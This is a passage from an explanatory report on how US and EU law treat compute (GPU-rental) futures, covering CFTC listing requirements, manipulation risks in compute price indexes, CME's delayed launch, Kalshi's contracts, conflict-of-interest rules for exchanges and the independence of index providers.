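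Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a closer precedent for that kind of advantage. It ran a trading website, EnronOnline, on which it was the buyer or seller in every deal, so it knew more about the market than anyone else. FERC's staff estimated that Enron made more than $500 million in speculative profits from the site in 2000 and 2001. The staff also found that Enron had manipulated thinly traded physical markets to profit on financial contracts, and recommended banning platforms on which one company takes the other side of every trade.

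None of the compute marketplaces is known to be the counterparty to every trade, as EnronOnline was. Banning platforms like EnronOnline would therefore leave a gap, because an operator can learn about buyers' plans without trading with them. If it passed those plans to an affiliate, its customers would not have the warning that FTX's customers got when their deposits went missing.

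## What must a US exchange show before it lists compute futures?

A US derivatives exchange must send the CFTC the terms of every new contract before listing it, and must follow 23 "core principles" in the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures. The exchange is a business, but it also writes and enforces the rules for its own traders. In its request for comment, the CFTC repeats an older description of such an exchange as "a corporation charged with the public trust". FTX's main company never registered with the CFTC, so the agency had no chance to examine the company's contracts before customers traded them.

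### Two routes to a listing

An exchange can either certify that a new contract complies with the law or ask the CFTC to approve it. Self-certification is much faster, because the exchange can open trading on the business day after it files. CME listed bitcoin futures this way in 2017. If the CFTC objects, it must act against the contract, for example by starting proceedings over a false certification.

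If the exchange requests approval, it waits for the CFTC to decide. The agency normally has 45 days and can take another 45 if the contract raises novel or complex issues. After 90 days, it needs the exchange's consent to continue. The law requires the agency to approve the contract unless it finds that the contract would break the Act or the agency's own rules, so doubts alone don't justify a refusal.

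The contract has to meet the same standard whether or not the exchange asks the CFTC for approval. An exchange may still prefer to ask, because traders and clearing members will be more confident that the CFTC won't halt the contract after they have built up positions. That confidence matters more for a new kind of contract, such as one on GPU rents, than for a contract on another grade of wheat.

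### Three duties, applied to private prices

Under Core Principle 3, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". To meet this standard under CFTC guidance, a cash-settled contract must have a settlement price that is reliable, acceptable to the industry, publicly available and timely. The price must also come from a cash market (the market for the good itself) that is liquid enough and hard to manipulate.

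Whether a compute index passes depends a lot on which prices it uses.

| Test | Index of posted rates | Index of private contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Weak when GPUs are sold out at the posted price | Good, if companies report every deal honestly |
| Publicly available | Anyone can check the price and its inputs | Outsiders see only the final figure |
| Timely | Can update every hour | May lag by weeks |
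| Based on a liquid market | Covers a small part of the spending | Covers most of the spending, but may include few deals in any one month |
| Hard to manipulate | A supplier can change its own rate for free | Someone must file a false report or sign a distorted deal |

Collecting and checking private contracts takes time, which can leave a futures settlement price far behind the market. If an index provider took a month to do this and rents rose as fast as Ornn's index did in spring 2026, futures would settle at $2.00 when the market had already reached $3.26. Hedgers would get the previous month's price, however accurately the index had measured it.

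"Publicly available" could also refer to the index alone, or to the names and weights of the neoclouds behind it as well. Silicon Data can publish its index every day without naming the neoclouds, and CME can give the CFTC the names and weights in confidence. The CFTC could then check the method, but a small neocloud trading the futures could not. The guidance also expects an exchange's rules to explain fully how it calculates the final settlement price, which is difficult if part of the calculation is secret.

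A manipulable index is less dangerous if nobody can hold a very large position. Core Principle 5 therefore covers position limits, and the CFTC asked how an exchange should estimate "deliverable supply", the amount that sellers could realistically deliver. In physical commodities, the usual ceiling for one trader near expiry is 25% of that supply. The result depends heavily on what the exchange counts:

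- If it counts only the 500,000 GPU-hours in the earlier index example, the limit is 171 contracts.
- If it counts 50,000 H100s that customers could rent somewhere for a month (an assumed figure), the limit is 12,500 contracts.

In the earlier example, a trader could profit from overpaying for GPUs only if they held more than about 685 contracts. The first limit would prevent this, while the second would allow a position 18 times that size. But the first would also stop a neocloud from hedging more than 171 GPUs. Exchanges can exempt genuine hedgers from the limits, but the biggest hedgers in this market may be neoclouds, which are also well placed to move the index.

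The third duty is surveillance. Core Principle 4 makes the exchange responsible for preventing manipulation and distorted settlement prices. For cash-settled contracts, CFTC rules require an exchange to have access to its traders' dealings in the market that determines the settlement price, so CME could ask a neocloud that trades its futures for the neocloud's rental contracts. CME would not have that power over a neocloud that contributes prices but never trades futures, even if the neocloud's owner traded them through another company.

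The CFTC has suggested an information-sharing agreement with every supplier in the index, which would close that gap. However, private contracts often include confidentiality clauses, so a supplier might need its customers' permission to share the contracts. The CFTC asked whether the necessary surveillance was legally as well as technically feasible.

### What the CFTC doubts

The CFTC issued its request for comment on August 19, 2026. Chairman Michael Selig cast the only recorded vote. According to Sidley's law-firm summary, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the agency sees obstacles as well as possible benefits for risk management and price discovery.

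The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet have the features of a typical futures commodity. One GPU-hour can't freely replace another, the industry hasn't agreed on a standard unit, and trading may be too thin. The agency also isn't sure what the underlying commodity should be. It expects most contracts to be based on the rental price of a chip, but raises the possibility of using a stated volume of AI tokens instead.

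It also raises the concern that dominant companies have enough pricing power to manipulate the market or give some customers better terms than others. This concern seems the most serious. An exchange can deal with differences between GPU-hours by defining its contract narrowly, as CME has done with separate contracts for the H100 and B200. But it cannot add suppliers by changing the definition, and a narrow definition usually leaves fewer of them.

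A commodity needn't be storable to support futures, and the CFTC mentions electricity as a precedent. But compute has no equivalent of the grid operator. In many US power markets, the grid operator runs the auction and publishes the prices, so the settlement price doesn't depend on what companies choose to report.

Many of the CFTC's questions concern facts that nobody has published. It asked how much on-demand, spot and reserved capacity is traded, how many separate parties take part and whether any prices are public. It also asked what minimum volume, number of trades and number of contributors a settlement price should require. Any minimum would be a compromise, since a strict one might exclude every existing index.

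Whether a futures contract may settle on data that the CFTC can't observe or verify is a harder question. If it may not, exchanges can't use private deals, which account for most of the money spent on compute. A middle course would be to let the index provider keep the terms of those deals confidential from the public but not from the exchange and the CFTC.

The agency also asked whether the companies that supply the capacity are the ones best placed to influence the reference price, and whether this differs from other commodities. The overlap isn't new, since large oil companies also trade oil futures. But an oil producer usually has to make a trade to affect a benchmark, while a neocloud can affect some compute indexes by changing the prices listed on its website.

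Futures could also change how suppliers write their contracts. Suppose a neocloud with 15% of an index's weight has sold 1,000 of CME's futures. It cuts its hourly rate by 20 cents and adds a setup fee that costs its customers as much as the cut saves them. The index falls by three cents, and the neocloud gains $21,900 on its futures. The neocloud really charges the new prices, so an index provider would catch this only if it counted fees as well as hourly rates.

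Lawyers differ on how to read the request. Larsen and colleagues stress that it doesn't propose rules, while Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026) treats it as a sign that rules are coming. Selig's statement in Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) supports the second reading, since he calls the request "the first step toward establishing clear rules of the road". He also said America could not win the AI race without a strong derivatives market for compute, so he seems more interested in how to list these contracts than in whether to list them.

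### What the comment letters argued

Comments were due by October 20. Nine days later, Srinivasan (2026) reported more than 100 responses in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

One of the more detailed proposals came from the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange known for perpetual futures. The group wants the CFTC to allow contracts on both GPU rents and token prices, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It argues that the two contracts would suit different users, because falling rents hurt data centers and their lenders, while rising token prices hurt companies that build on AI models.

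One clear advantage of token prices is that AI companies advertise them. But a few AI labs set many of the prices that matter, so the CFTC's concern about dominant suppliers would apply here too.

The group also supports perpetual contracts, which never expire. Regular "funding" payments between buyers and sellers keep such a contract close to its index. If it trades above the index, buyers pay sellers, which encourages people to sell until the gap closes. A neocloud could hold one position for years instead of replacing its futures every month, but it would have to make or receive funding payments throughout, and their total is hard to predict. The CFTC had asked whether perpetuals offer anything that dated futures can't, and what extra risks they bring. One risk is that a distorted index could affect every funding payment instead of one final settlement.

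In return for permission, the group proposes surveillance, limits on positions and borrowing, and public index methods. Exchanges would also have to show what funding rates mean in dollars. The group would let several indexes coexist if each met a reliability standard. *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the group also wants the CFTC to judge perpetuals case by case under the agency's existing procedures.

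The group cites electricity, natural gas and Brent crude as models. Brent may be the most useful. Its publisher has added new types of crude as output from the original North Sea fields fell, and a GPU index will similarly have to replace ageing chips. Natural gas is a less reassuring example because traders once sent false reports to its index publishers.

Other known positions are also favorable. Lai reported that Ornn wants the CFTC to apply existing law through broad principles. Targeted News Service lists a letter from PTG supporting regulated compute derivatives. PTG is probably the FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, as DRW does. Targeted News Service also lists a letter from Paradigm, an investment firm that has backed Kalshi, urging the CFTC to help these markets develop, and gives support for the AI buildout as the reason.

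All four respondents, or the companies behind them, stand to gain if trading grows. Ornn would earn more from its index, trading firms would get a new market, and Hyperliquid and Kalshi already run exchanges. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the indexes are sound. Coverage of the letters has focused on firms like these, so the positions of AI labs, cloud companies and critics are much less clear. The cloud companies' answers could matter most, because these companies hold the private contracts and could tell the CFTC what share of capacity trades at undisclosed prices.

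### How CME's October launch slipped

CME Group (2026) announced on May 12 that it planned to launch compute futures "later this year". On August 11 it set the launch date as October 5, subject to the CFTC's review.

Less than a week later, a White House record showed that the CFTC was preparing a public consultation. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) pointed out that this didn't by itself postpone CME's contracts. But the 60-day comment period ran until October 20, so if CME had launched on October 5 as planned, the futures would have started trading 15 days before the deadline for comments on whether and how the CFTC should allow them.

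In September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. The CFTC then extended its review to November 9. It cited "novel or complex issues" and the unfinished consultation, according to EconoTimes.

These dates suggest that CME asked for approval instead of certifying the contracts itself. A 90-day review that began on August 11 would end exactly on November 9. The schedule left the CFTC 20 days to consider more than 100 responses. On October 23, *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) quoted CME's Terry Duffy as hoping for approval "sooner rather than later".

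November 9 passed without a launch. The Financial Times reported a further extension. If it began that day, it would last until at least January 8, 2027. Since the CFTC can't spend more than 90 days on an approval request without the exchange's consent, CME probably agreed to the extra time, or withdrew its request and filed again. Insisting on a decision could have led to a refusal. CME could also have switched to self-certification, but it would have had to vouch for the contracts just after its regulator had published a list of doubts about them.

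### Where the other plans stand

CME's competitors are also waiting for approval. In August, Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* (2026) reported that Architect had applied to launch a US exchange for futures and options on compute costs. In May, Architect had bought an exchange with a CFTC license, but it evidently still needed the agency's permission for its plans.

| Planned or existing contract | Index | Status in early December 2026 |
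|---|---|---|
| CME futures on the H100 and B200 | Silicon Data | Under CFTC review, with no launch before early 2027 |
| ICE futures | Ornn for one set, NATIVX for another | Announced but not trading |
| Architect's US futures and options | Reports differ | Seeking approval as of mid-November |
| Nodal futures | Compute Desk | Seeking approval as of mid-November |
| Pluto's exchange and clearing house | Unclear | Applications "materially complete", according to Pluto |
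| Kalshi's weekly and monthly contracts | Unclear | Trading |
| Architect's perpetual futures in Bermuda | Unclear | Trading outside the US |

These contracts use different indexes, so even if the CFTC decided in CME's favour, ICE and Nodal would each still have to show that their own settlement price is reliable. But some of the CFTC's answers would apply to every exchange, especially on whether a contract can settle on data that the agency can't verify.

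The delay may help CME's rivals. Traders tend to choose markets where others already trade, so the first large US contract could make its index the industry standard before anyone has carefully compared the alternatives. If several contracts start trading at about the same time, hedgers will have more influence over which index succeeds.

Waiting also has risks for neoclouds and AI companies that want to hedge now. They can use Kalshi, trade abroad or arrange private swaps like FalconX's, which large, sophisticated parties can enter without an exchange listing, but they may face a weaker counterparty or a less carefully tested settlement price than CME would offer. The CFTC's review therefore mainly keeps the largest US exchanges out of compute-index trading while the agency decides what to require of them.

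### Does Kalshi get easier treatment?

Duffy's complaint of double standards is based on a real inconsistency. Kalshi is a US exchange governed by the same law as CME, and Core Principle 3 applies to every contract it lists. If GPU prices are too opaque to settle CME's futures, they may also be too opaque to settle Kalshi's contracts.

The timing weakens Duffy's point about a "long review". Bautzer reported the complaint on August 21, so if CME filed on August 11, the formal review was only ten days old. Duffy was presumably objecting to the wait ahead or to earlier discussions with the agency. CME also competes with Kalshi in other products. A CME subsidiary is suing the CFTC for approving Kalshi's bitcoin perpetuals, and a federal judge has ruled that the agency must hand over its records of the decision, according to Law360's *CFTC Can't Withhold Records In Chicago Exchange's Perps Suit*.

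Kalshi may have certified its compute contracts itself, which is faster than seeking CFTC approval. If so, the contracts' existence doesn't show that the agency found their settlement price reliable.

The products probably differ in form too. Kalshi's best-known contracts pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Assuming its compute contracts work the same way, a contract might pay $1 if the H100 price ends the month above $2.40. The table compares 40,000 such contracts, bought at 50 cents each, with 100 CME futures bought at $2.40.

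| Reference price at the end | Result on the futures | Result on the yes/no contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | –$43,800 | –$20,000 |
| $2.39 | –$730 | –$20,000 |
| $2.41 | +$730 | +$20,000 |
| $3.00 | +$43,800 | +$20,000 |

The futures track an AI company's rental bill much better than yes/no contracts do, because the payment grows with the price. A buyer of yes/no contracts knows its maximum loss from the start and normally pays it upfront, so it never faces a margin call. A trader could build something close to a future from enough yes/no contracts at different prices ($2.50, $2.60 and so on), so the two products are more similar than they look.

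Yes/no contracts also give their holders a stronger incentive than futures do to manipulate the index when the price is close to the threshold. Moving the index from $2.39 to $2.41 is worth $40,000 to the holder of the yes/no contracts but $1,460 to the holder of the futures.

Kalshi's market may be too small for anyone to profit much from distorting it, whereas banks and large trading firms could quickly build big positions at CME. This is the best argument for treating the two exchanges differently, and it would justify a closer look at CME's position limits and surveillance. Kalshi would still need a reliable settlement price, because its customers include ordinary individuals who are unlikely to notice a two-cent distortion. The CFTC could remove the inconsistency either by approving CME's futures or by asking Kalshi for the same evidence.

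## Which rules limit conflicts of interest, and whom do they miss?

An exchange can meet every requirement for listing a contract and still have owners who profit from how it treats other traders. US law already requires exchanges and clearing houses to minimize conflicts of interest, but lets them decide most of the details. In July 2026 the CFTC proposed more specific rules. Index providers are mostly subject only to voluntary principles, and the US appears to have no conflict-of-interest rules written for brokers or marketplaces that deal in actual GPU capacity.

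### When an exchange's affiliate trades on the exchange

Exchanges have long shared owners with clearing houses, but sharing an owner with a firm that trades on the exchange is newer. According to the CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), which sets out the proposed rules, about eight of the 27 US futures exchanges have an affiliated market maker. At least six let an affiliate trade for its own account.

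The CFTC considers trading by an exchange's affiliate on that exchange the most serious of the conflicts it reviewed. An exchange decides how fast traders get data, which order comes first and what fees each firm pays. It also sees confidential orders and investigates misconduct. If it favors its affiliate, its owners can profit directly at the expense of whoever took the other side of the trade. The CFTC concluded that disclosure and internal procedures can't adequately control that incentive.

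The proposal would therefore ban an affiliate from trading for its own account on the exchange, unless it acts only as a market maker and the arrangement meets these conditions:

- The exchange fills the affiliate's orders last at every price.
- The affiliate continuously offers to buy and sell, within set hours and price gaps, and doesn't bet on the direction of prices.
- Other firms can join any incentive program on terms at least as good.
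- An independent company monitors the affiliate's finances and the exchange's conflict procedures, and certifies every year that both comply with the rules.
- Traders see a plain notice about the affiliate before their first order of each session.

Suppose the affiliate bids $2.40 per GPU-hour for 100 H100 contracts, and an unrelated firm later makes the same bid for 50. A neocloud then sells 80 contracts. In most order books, all 80 would go to the affiliate because it bid first. Under the proposal, the unrelated firm would get 50 and the affiliate 30. The affiliate could still get all 80 by bidding $2.41, but it would pay the neocloud an extra $7.30 per contract.

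The CFTC expects this condition to shrink the affiliate's role as competitors arrive. But the condition has no effect when the affiliate is the only firm quoting prices, which could easily happen in a new compute contract. The CFTC asks whether the other conditions would protect customers enough.

Among the venues that already list compute contracts, the ban matters most for Kalshi, which has had an affiliated market maker, Kalshi Trading. It doesn't seem to be public whether the affiliate trades the compute contracts.

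The proposal's conditions apply to trading by an exchange's affiliates, which are companies that control the exchange, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. K&L Gates' *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the definition of control as the power to direct a company's "management and policies", through votes, a contract or other means. The definition has no ownership threshold, so a trading firm with 20% of an exchange's shares but no such power could trade there without meeting any of the conditions. A firm with fewer shares but a contract that let it direct management would have to meet them. The CFTC argues that power over management creates the conflict, but asks whether the rules should also cover smaller stakes.

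The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the ban also does not cover swap execution facilities, the regulated platforms where large traders deal in swaps. If compute swaps like FalconX's moved to such a platform, one of its affiliates could bet on GPU prices there. The platform would only need general procedures to manage the conflict, such as separate staff, offices and computer systems.

### Boards, clearing houses and brokers

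CFTC guidance already recommends that at least 35% of a futures exchange's directors be "public directors", people with no material relationship to the exchange. The proposal would make this a binding rule. A ten-member board would need at least four public directors, but the other six could outvote them.

The regulatory oversight committee may matter more, because only public directors can sit on it. It supervises the exchange's chief regulatory officer and reviews the budget and pay of the staff who police trading, so an executive who wanted to protect a profitable affiliate would find it harder to cut those jobs. The CFTC believes most exchanges already follow this guidance, so the rule would mainly stop them from dropping it.

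The test for public directors focuses on ties to the exchange and its members. For example, it excludes someone whose firm earns more than $100,000 a year from the exchange for legal, accounting or consulting work. Index license fees aren't among the listed payments. A director of an index provider could still fail the general test of having no material relationship, but the exchange's board decides that.

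Under the proposal, clearing houses would face lighter rules than exchanges. A clearing house with an affiliated clearing member would have to keep its systems, staff and offices separate from the affiliate's, record each conflict and how it was resolved, and disclose the relationship publicly. Five of the 24 clearing houses registered with the CFTC have such an affiliate, which they might favor by requiring too little margin or waiting too long to declare a default. The Futures Industry Association, a trade group, raised both concerns in 2023 and cited FTX's treatment of Alameda.

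The CFTC did not propose limiting the affiliate's trading volume or requiring extra money to cover its risks, according to Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures*. It also decided against making clearing houses use up an affiliate's payments into the default fund before drawing on other members' money. In the earlier default example, that rule would have spared the other members their $2,300 loss if an affiliated member had paid at least that much into the fund.

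Brokers that hold futures customers' money would mainly have a new duty to tell customers about any affiliated exchange or clearing house and the risks the affiliation creates. An exchange could no longer be the lead financial examiner of its own affiliated broker. Any broker could instead choose as its lead examiner the National Futures Association (NFA), an industry regulator that runs no market and has no trading affiliates.

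This affects CME, which co-owns the broker F&O Financial. CME has already handed the job of examining F&O to the NFA, but it still examines other brokers that may compete with F&O. Those brokers could use the new option to keep their confidential financial records away from a competitor's part-owner. Any that switched would have to stay with the NFA for at least three examination cycles.

Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly all these duties fall on the registered exchange, clearing house or broker rather than on an unregistered affiliate. If an affiliated market maker broke the conditions, it would lose its right to trade on the exchange, but the exchange would be the one that had failed to comply.

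### Objections, and an earlier attempt

The comment period ended on October 5, and the CFTC doesn't appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026. In the proposal, it asks 77 numbered questions, including whether to ban affiliates' trading altogether, which Davis Polk takes as a sign that the outcome is open. Chairman Michael Selig said in April that regulators should apply the "minimum effective dose of regulation", so a complete ban seems unlikely.

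Most of the objections the CFTC discusses come from a 2023 consultation, before it had proposed these conditions. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that nothing could mitigate the conflicts and that the CFTC should ban these affiliations. CME described an affiliate that trades for itself as an "inherent and stark conflict" and called for strict limits on this business model, which some of its newer competitors use. Cboe, another exchange operator, questioned why an exchange needed a trading affiliate on an ongoing basis when it could pay unrelated firms to quote prices.

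The CFTC argues that independent market makers often avoid a new exchange until it has enough trading, while traders avoid it until someone quotes prices. Prediction markets also list many small, short-lived contracts that outside firms may never find worth their time. This argument is weaker for CME, which plans only two compute products and probably wouldn't need its own trading firm to attract interest in them.

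Exchanges mostly wanted to keep broad principles for other kinds of affiliation, such as with brokers. ICE supported that approach but said information barriers alone would not resolve the conflict when an exchange examines its own broker. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, says in *Direct Clearing of Derivatives by Retail Participants* that owning a broker and a clearing house creates different conflicts from owning an exchange and a clearing house, because a broker takes financial risks, while exchanges and clearing houses exist partly to manage them.

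Other problems are practical. Filling the affiliate's orders last works in an order book, but there may be no queue when a trader asks a few firms for quotes or arranges a deal privately, as CME's planned contracts would allow. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher notes that the proposal would apply financial checks designed for brokers with customers' money to trading firms that have no customers. K&L Gates notes that the minimum procedures for futures exchanges refer only to an affiliated broker, although the CFTC's explanation covers other affiliated participants. This looks like a drafting error that the final rule could fix.

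The CFTC previously tried to tighten conflict rules in March 2024, when it published a proposal titled *Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities Regarding Governance* (2024), which focused on how exchanges police their markets. It would have set fitness standards for the people in charge, limited the use of confidential information and required more notice of ownership changes. Unlike the 2026 proposal, it also covered the boards of swap execution facilities.

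The CFTC withdrew the proposal in September 2025, on the vote of Acting Chairman Caroline Pham. In its withdrawal notice of the same title (2025), the agency explained that it wanted to reconsider the rules in light of changes in the industry, and that many exchanges belonged to corporate groups with their own standards. Pham believed at the time that the agency should drop proposals that added "excessive and unnecessary costs", according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws duplicative and unnecessary proposed rulemakings*.

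Ten months later, the CFTC reached a different conclusion about voluntary standards. It found that exchanges' own safeguards had helped but were uneven, and that an exchange could weaken or abandon them at any time. The number of registered futures exchanges had also grown, from 17 in January 2024 to 27 by the time of the new proposal.

### What the benchmark principles ask of an index provider

None of these proposed rules covers index providers. The main standards for them come from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national financial regulators. It issued *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* in 2012 and *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* in 2013, after investigators found that banks had submitted false interest rates to the Libor benchmark.

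| | Financial benchmarks | Oil price reporting agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Manage and disclose conflicts; set up independent oversight if ownership creates them | Keep commercial interests from influencing prices; separate duties and reporting lines |
| Method | Publish it, explain material changes and consult users | Publish it, explain material changes and consult users |
| Data | Anchor the benchmark in real trades between independent parties, with other data where needed | Put completed trades first, then bids and offers, then other information |
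| Audit | Periodic review by an independent internal or external auditor, depending partly on the conflicts | Annual review by an independent external auditor, with published results |

IOSCO wrote the oil principles for publishers whose staff assess prices from trades, bids and other reports, but encouraged their use for other commodities. A GPU index based on surveys resembles an oil assessment, while one that applies a fixed formula to listings is closer to a financial benchmark. Which set of principles an index follows affects users because only the oil principles always call for an annual outside audit.

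Both sets of rules would be hard for an index of posted rates to meet. Firm offers to sell count as useful evidence under both, so an index provider has another reason to check that customers can rent at a posted rate.

The financial principles also apply to the ownership of Silicon Data. When a provider's owners have conflicting interests, the principles call for an independent oversight group whose mix of members counterbalances those interests. For Silicon Data, that could mean seats for neoclouds and AI companies that own no shares in it. The principles don't prohibit trading firms from owning the provider.

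IOSCO can't fine an index provider or order it to change its method. Its principles become enforceable only if a national regulator writes them into its rules or an exchange includes them in a contract. The United States has no general licensing system for index providers.

Under the CFTC's guidance for cash-settled futures, an exchange should verify that an outside index provider's business practices reduce the opportunity and incentive for manipulation. The guidance gives examples, such as banning the provider's employees from trading derivatives, but doesn't specifically mention the provider's owners. It also doesn't address an exchange that owns part of the provider it is supposed to check, as CME does.

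### Would EU law cover a compute index?

The EU turned many of the IOSCO principles into law with its Benchmarks Regulation of 2016, which covered most indexes used in financial products. A 2025 amendment narrowed the regulation. Since January 1, 2026, the full rules have applied mainly to benchmarks that regulators classify as critical or significant, and to certain climate and commodity benchmarks.

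A benchmark normally counts as significant when the products that use it are worth at least €50 billion on average over six months. One CME contract at $2.40 per GPU-hour covers $1,752 of compute, so an index would need roughly 30 million open contracts to reach that level. Regulators can also designate a smaller benchmark if it has few substitutes and its loss would do serious harm, but no compute index seems that important yet.

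Compute benchmarks are more likely to be covered as commodity benchmarks. That category has separate rules modeled on the oil principles, including an annual external audit. It doesn't depend on the €50 billion threshold, although lightly used benchmarks can be exempt. EU financial law defines commodities as fungible goods that a seller can deliver, and expressly includes electricity.

GPU time fits that definition poorly, because it is a service and GPU-hours vary widely. EU law also lists telecommunications bandwidth, which resembles compute in many ways, separately from commodities. The best counterargument is that electricity counts as a commodity, though nobody can hold it or easily store it either. A narrow, standardized grade of GPU time might also qualify, but without a ruling from a regulator or court, a compute index probably falls outside the commodity rules.

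This question matters for Perpetuals.com, whose planned contracts would trade on an EU-regulated venue and settle on Compute Desk's index. If the index is neither significant nor a commodity benchmark, the venue could use it without Compute Desk getting approval as a benchmark provider. EU market-abuse law would still prohibit anyone from supplying false data to manipulate the index, because that law applies to benchmarks of any size when a covered financial product uses them.

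### What the index providers claim, and who has checked

The compute index providers' public claims are mostly about their data, and outsiders have verified few of them. Silicon Data, Ornn, SemiAnalysis, GPU Markets and Pulse don't appear to have published independent reports on whether they follow either set of IOSCO principles.

Don Wilson called Silicon Data's index "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which is almost word for word the legal standard for futures contracts, but his firm owns shares in Silicon Data. CME has presumably examined the index for its application, but it is also a shareholder.

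CF Benchmarks has the strongest outside supervision, because the Financial Conduct Authority has authorized it under UK benchmark rules. This gives the regulator access to the firm's records and some power over how it manages conflicts. But the authorization was for the firm's established index business, and doesn't show that its draft H100 index measures GPU prices well.

A provider that describes itself as "IOSCO-aligned" may have only assessed itself. A useful assurance report would name the auditor, the index and the period covered, and would state whether the auditor tested index values or only read the provider's written policies. An auditor can confirm from written policies that Silicon Data has a rule against sharing confidential data with shareholders, but would have to check access logs and messages to find out whether anyone broke it.

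### Who is covered, function by function

General law fills some of the gaps. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits fraud, price manipulation and knowingly false reports that tend to affect the price of a commodity in interstate commerce. It defines commodities to include services on which futures trade or will trade. This definition is broader than the EU's and probably covers GPU rentals. The CFTC used the ban on false reports against the natural gas traders who misled private index publishers.

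These laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and the CFTC has to prove deceit, intent or at least recklessness, depending on the charge. Conflict rules can instead ban a risky arrangement before anyone misuses it. The table compares the U.S. conflict rules for each function.

| Function | Conflict rules now | What the 2026 proposal would add | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical broker | None specific to compute; contract, agency and fraud law | Nothing | May not have to disclose commissions |
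| Marketplace | None specific to compute; its own terms, fraud and antitrust law | Nothing | Operator can trade against customers and favor its own GPUs |
| Index provider | Voluntary principles; checks by the exchange that uses the index | Nothing | No regulator approves its owners or oversight |
| Derivatives exchange | General duty to minimize conflicts; guidance on boards | Limits on affiliates' trading; binding board rules | Owners without control; stakes in index providers |
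| Clearing house | General duty to minimize conflicts | Separation from affiliated members; public disclosure | No volume cap or extra financial safeguards |
| Trading firm with a minority stake in an index provider | Fraud and manipulation law; exchange rules if it trades there | Nothing | May lawfully know more than other traders about the index |

A physical broker's duties depend heavily on its contract. A broker that acts as the buyer's agent generally owes the buyer loyalty, and a secret commission from a supplier could breach that duty. But the contract may say that the broker represents the supplier, or neither side. In that case, a startup could pay the extra $224,000 from the earlier commission example without the broker breaking any rule, provided it hadn't lied about its fee.

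The gap is clearest for marketplaces. SF Compute trades for itself on the order book it runs. The CFTC proposal would allow a US futures exchange's affiliate to do this only as a market maker whose orders are filled after all others at the same price. SF Compute has no such obligation, because its customers buy actual GPU time. US law generally exempts contracts for later delivery of a physical commodity or service from futures regulation if both sides intend delivery. If most users began buying GPU time only to resell it at a profit, the CFTC might argue that the marketplace had become a futures exchange.

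A shared owner can also link a regulated firm to an unregulated one. If a trading firm controlled both a futures exchange and a GPU marketplace, the proposal would limit its trading on the exchange but not on the marketplace, even if the exchange's contracts settled on the marketplace's prices. The listing requirements and the general ban on manipulation would still apply.

### Why a minority stake is hard to regulate

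The CFTC's focus on control makes sense for favors that an exchange's leaders must order, such as changing its matching rules. It works less well for leaks of confidential information, since an employee can leak to a shareholder that doesn't control the exchange.

A firm with a small stake in an index provider can have a stronger incentive to misuse its confidential information than a firm that owns all of it. Suppose a trading firm can make $500,000 by learning early that the provider will change its method, and the resulting scandal would cut the provider's value by $2 million. If the firm owned the whole provider, it would lose $1.5 million overall. With a 10% stake, it would lose only $200,000 on its shares and come out $300,000 ahead, before any penalties.

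Whether the trade was illegal would depend on how the firm got the information. US commodities law has no general ban on trading with better information, since producers and other companies routinely hedge using what they know about their own business. But CFTC rules prohibit trading on information obtained by deception or in breach of a duty. If an employee leaked the planned change against the provider's policy, the CFTC would have a case. If the provider itself consulted its shareholders before announcing the change, deception would be harder to show.

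Customers' orders have stronger protection. If a buyer tells Compute Exchange it needs 4,000 B200s, a contract or a reasonable expectation of confidentiality may protect that information, so passing it to an affiliated trader could breach a duty to the buyer. But the buyer would have to find out about the disclosure before it could act. A futures exchange could see the trader's positions and ask for its records, but it wouldn't normally see the marketplace's messages.

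The CFTC asked about stakes that fall short of control, and including them could make its proposal cover more owners of exchanges. It still wouldn't cover DRW's stake in Silicon Data, because an index provider is neither an exchange nor a clearing house. The proposal would leave DRW free to trade futures that settle on Silicon Data's prices.

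## How could an intermediary be made independent, and at what cost?

Neoclouds and AI companies that want an index to be more independent than US law requires would have to press for that themselves, by asking who owns the provider and which safeguards it accepts. More independence can mean less data, less trading or higher fees, so it isn't always worth having.

### Four kinds of owner

An owner makes every decision that laws and contracts leave open, and usually has a claim on whatever money is left over.

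| Form | Who decides | Where the surplus goes | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Shareholders, through a board | Shareholders | Toward profit, including profit from the shareholders' other businesses |
| Members' cooperative | Users, often with one vote each | Members, as payments or lower fees | Toward the largest voting group |
| Non-profit body | A board | Back into the organization | Toward whoever appoints the board |
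| Public operator | A government | The public budget | Toward the government's own goals |

Nearly every compute intermediary is an investor-owned company. IndiaAI's portal comes closest to a public operator, and none seems to be a members' cooperative.

Non-profit status protects users less than it might seem to. *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization* (Pirrong, 1999) reports that almost all financial exchanges were non-profits until the 1990s, with their traders as members. Most also enforced minimum commissions until governments stopped the practice. Members could therefore collect from customers what the exchange couldn't pay them as dividends. At the two big Chicago futures exchanges, the memberships were often worth more than five times the exchange's assets. A Cato Institute article likewise argues that for-profit and non-profit exchanges differ only in degree, because the members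 of a non-profit exchange still want to make money from trading there.

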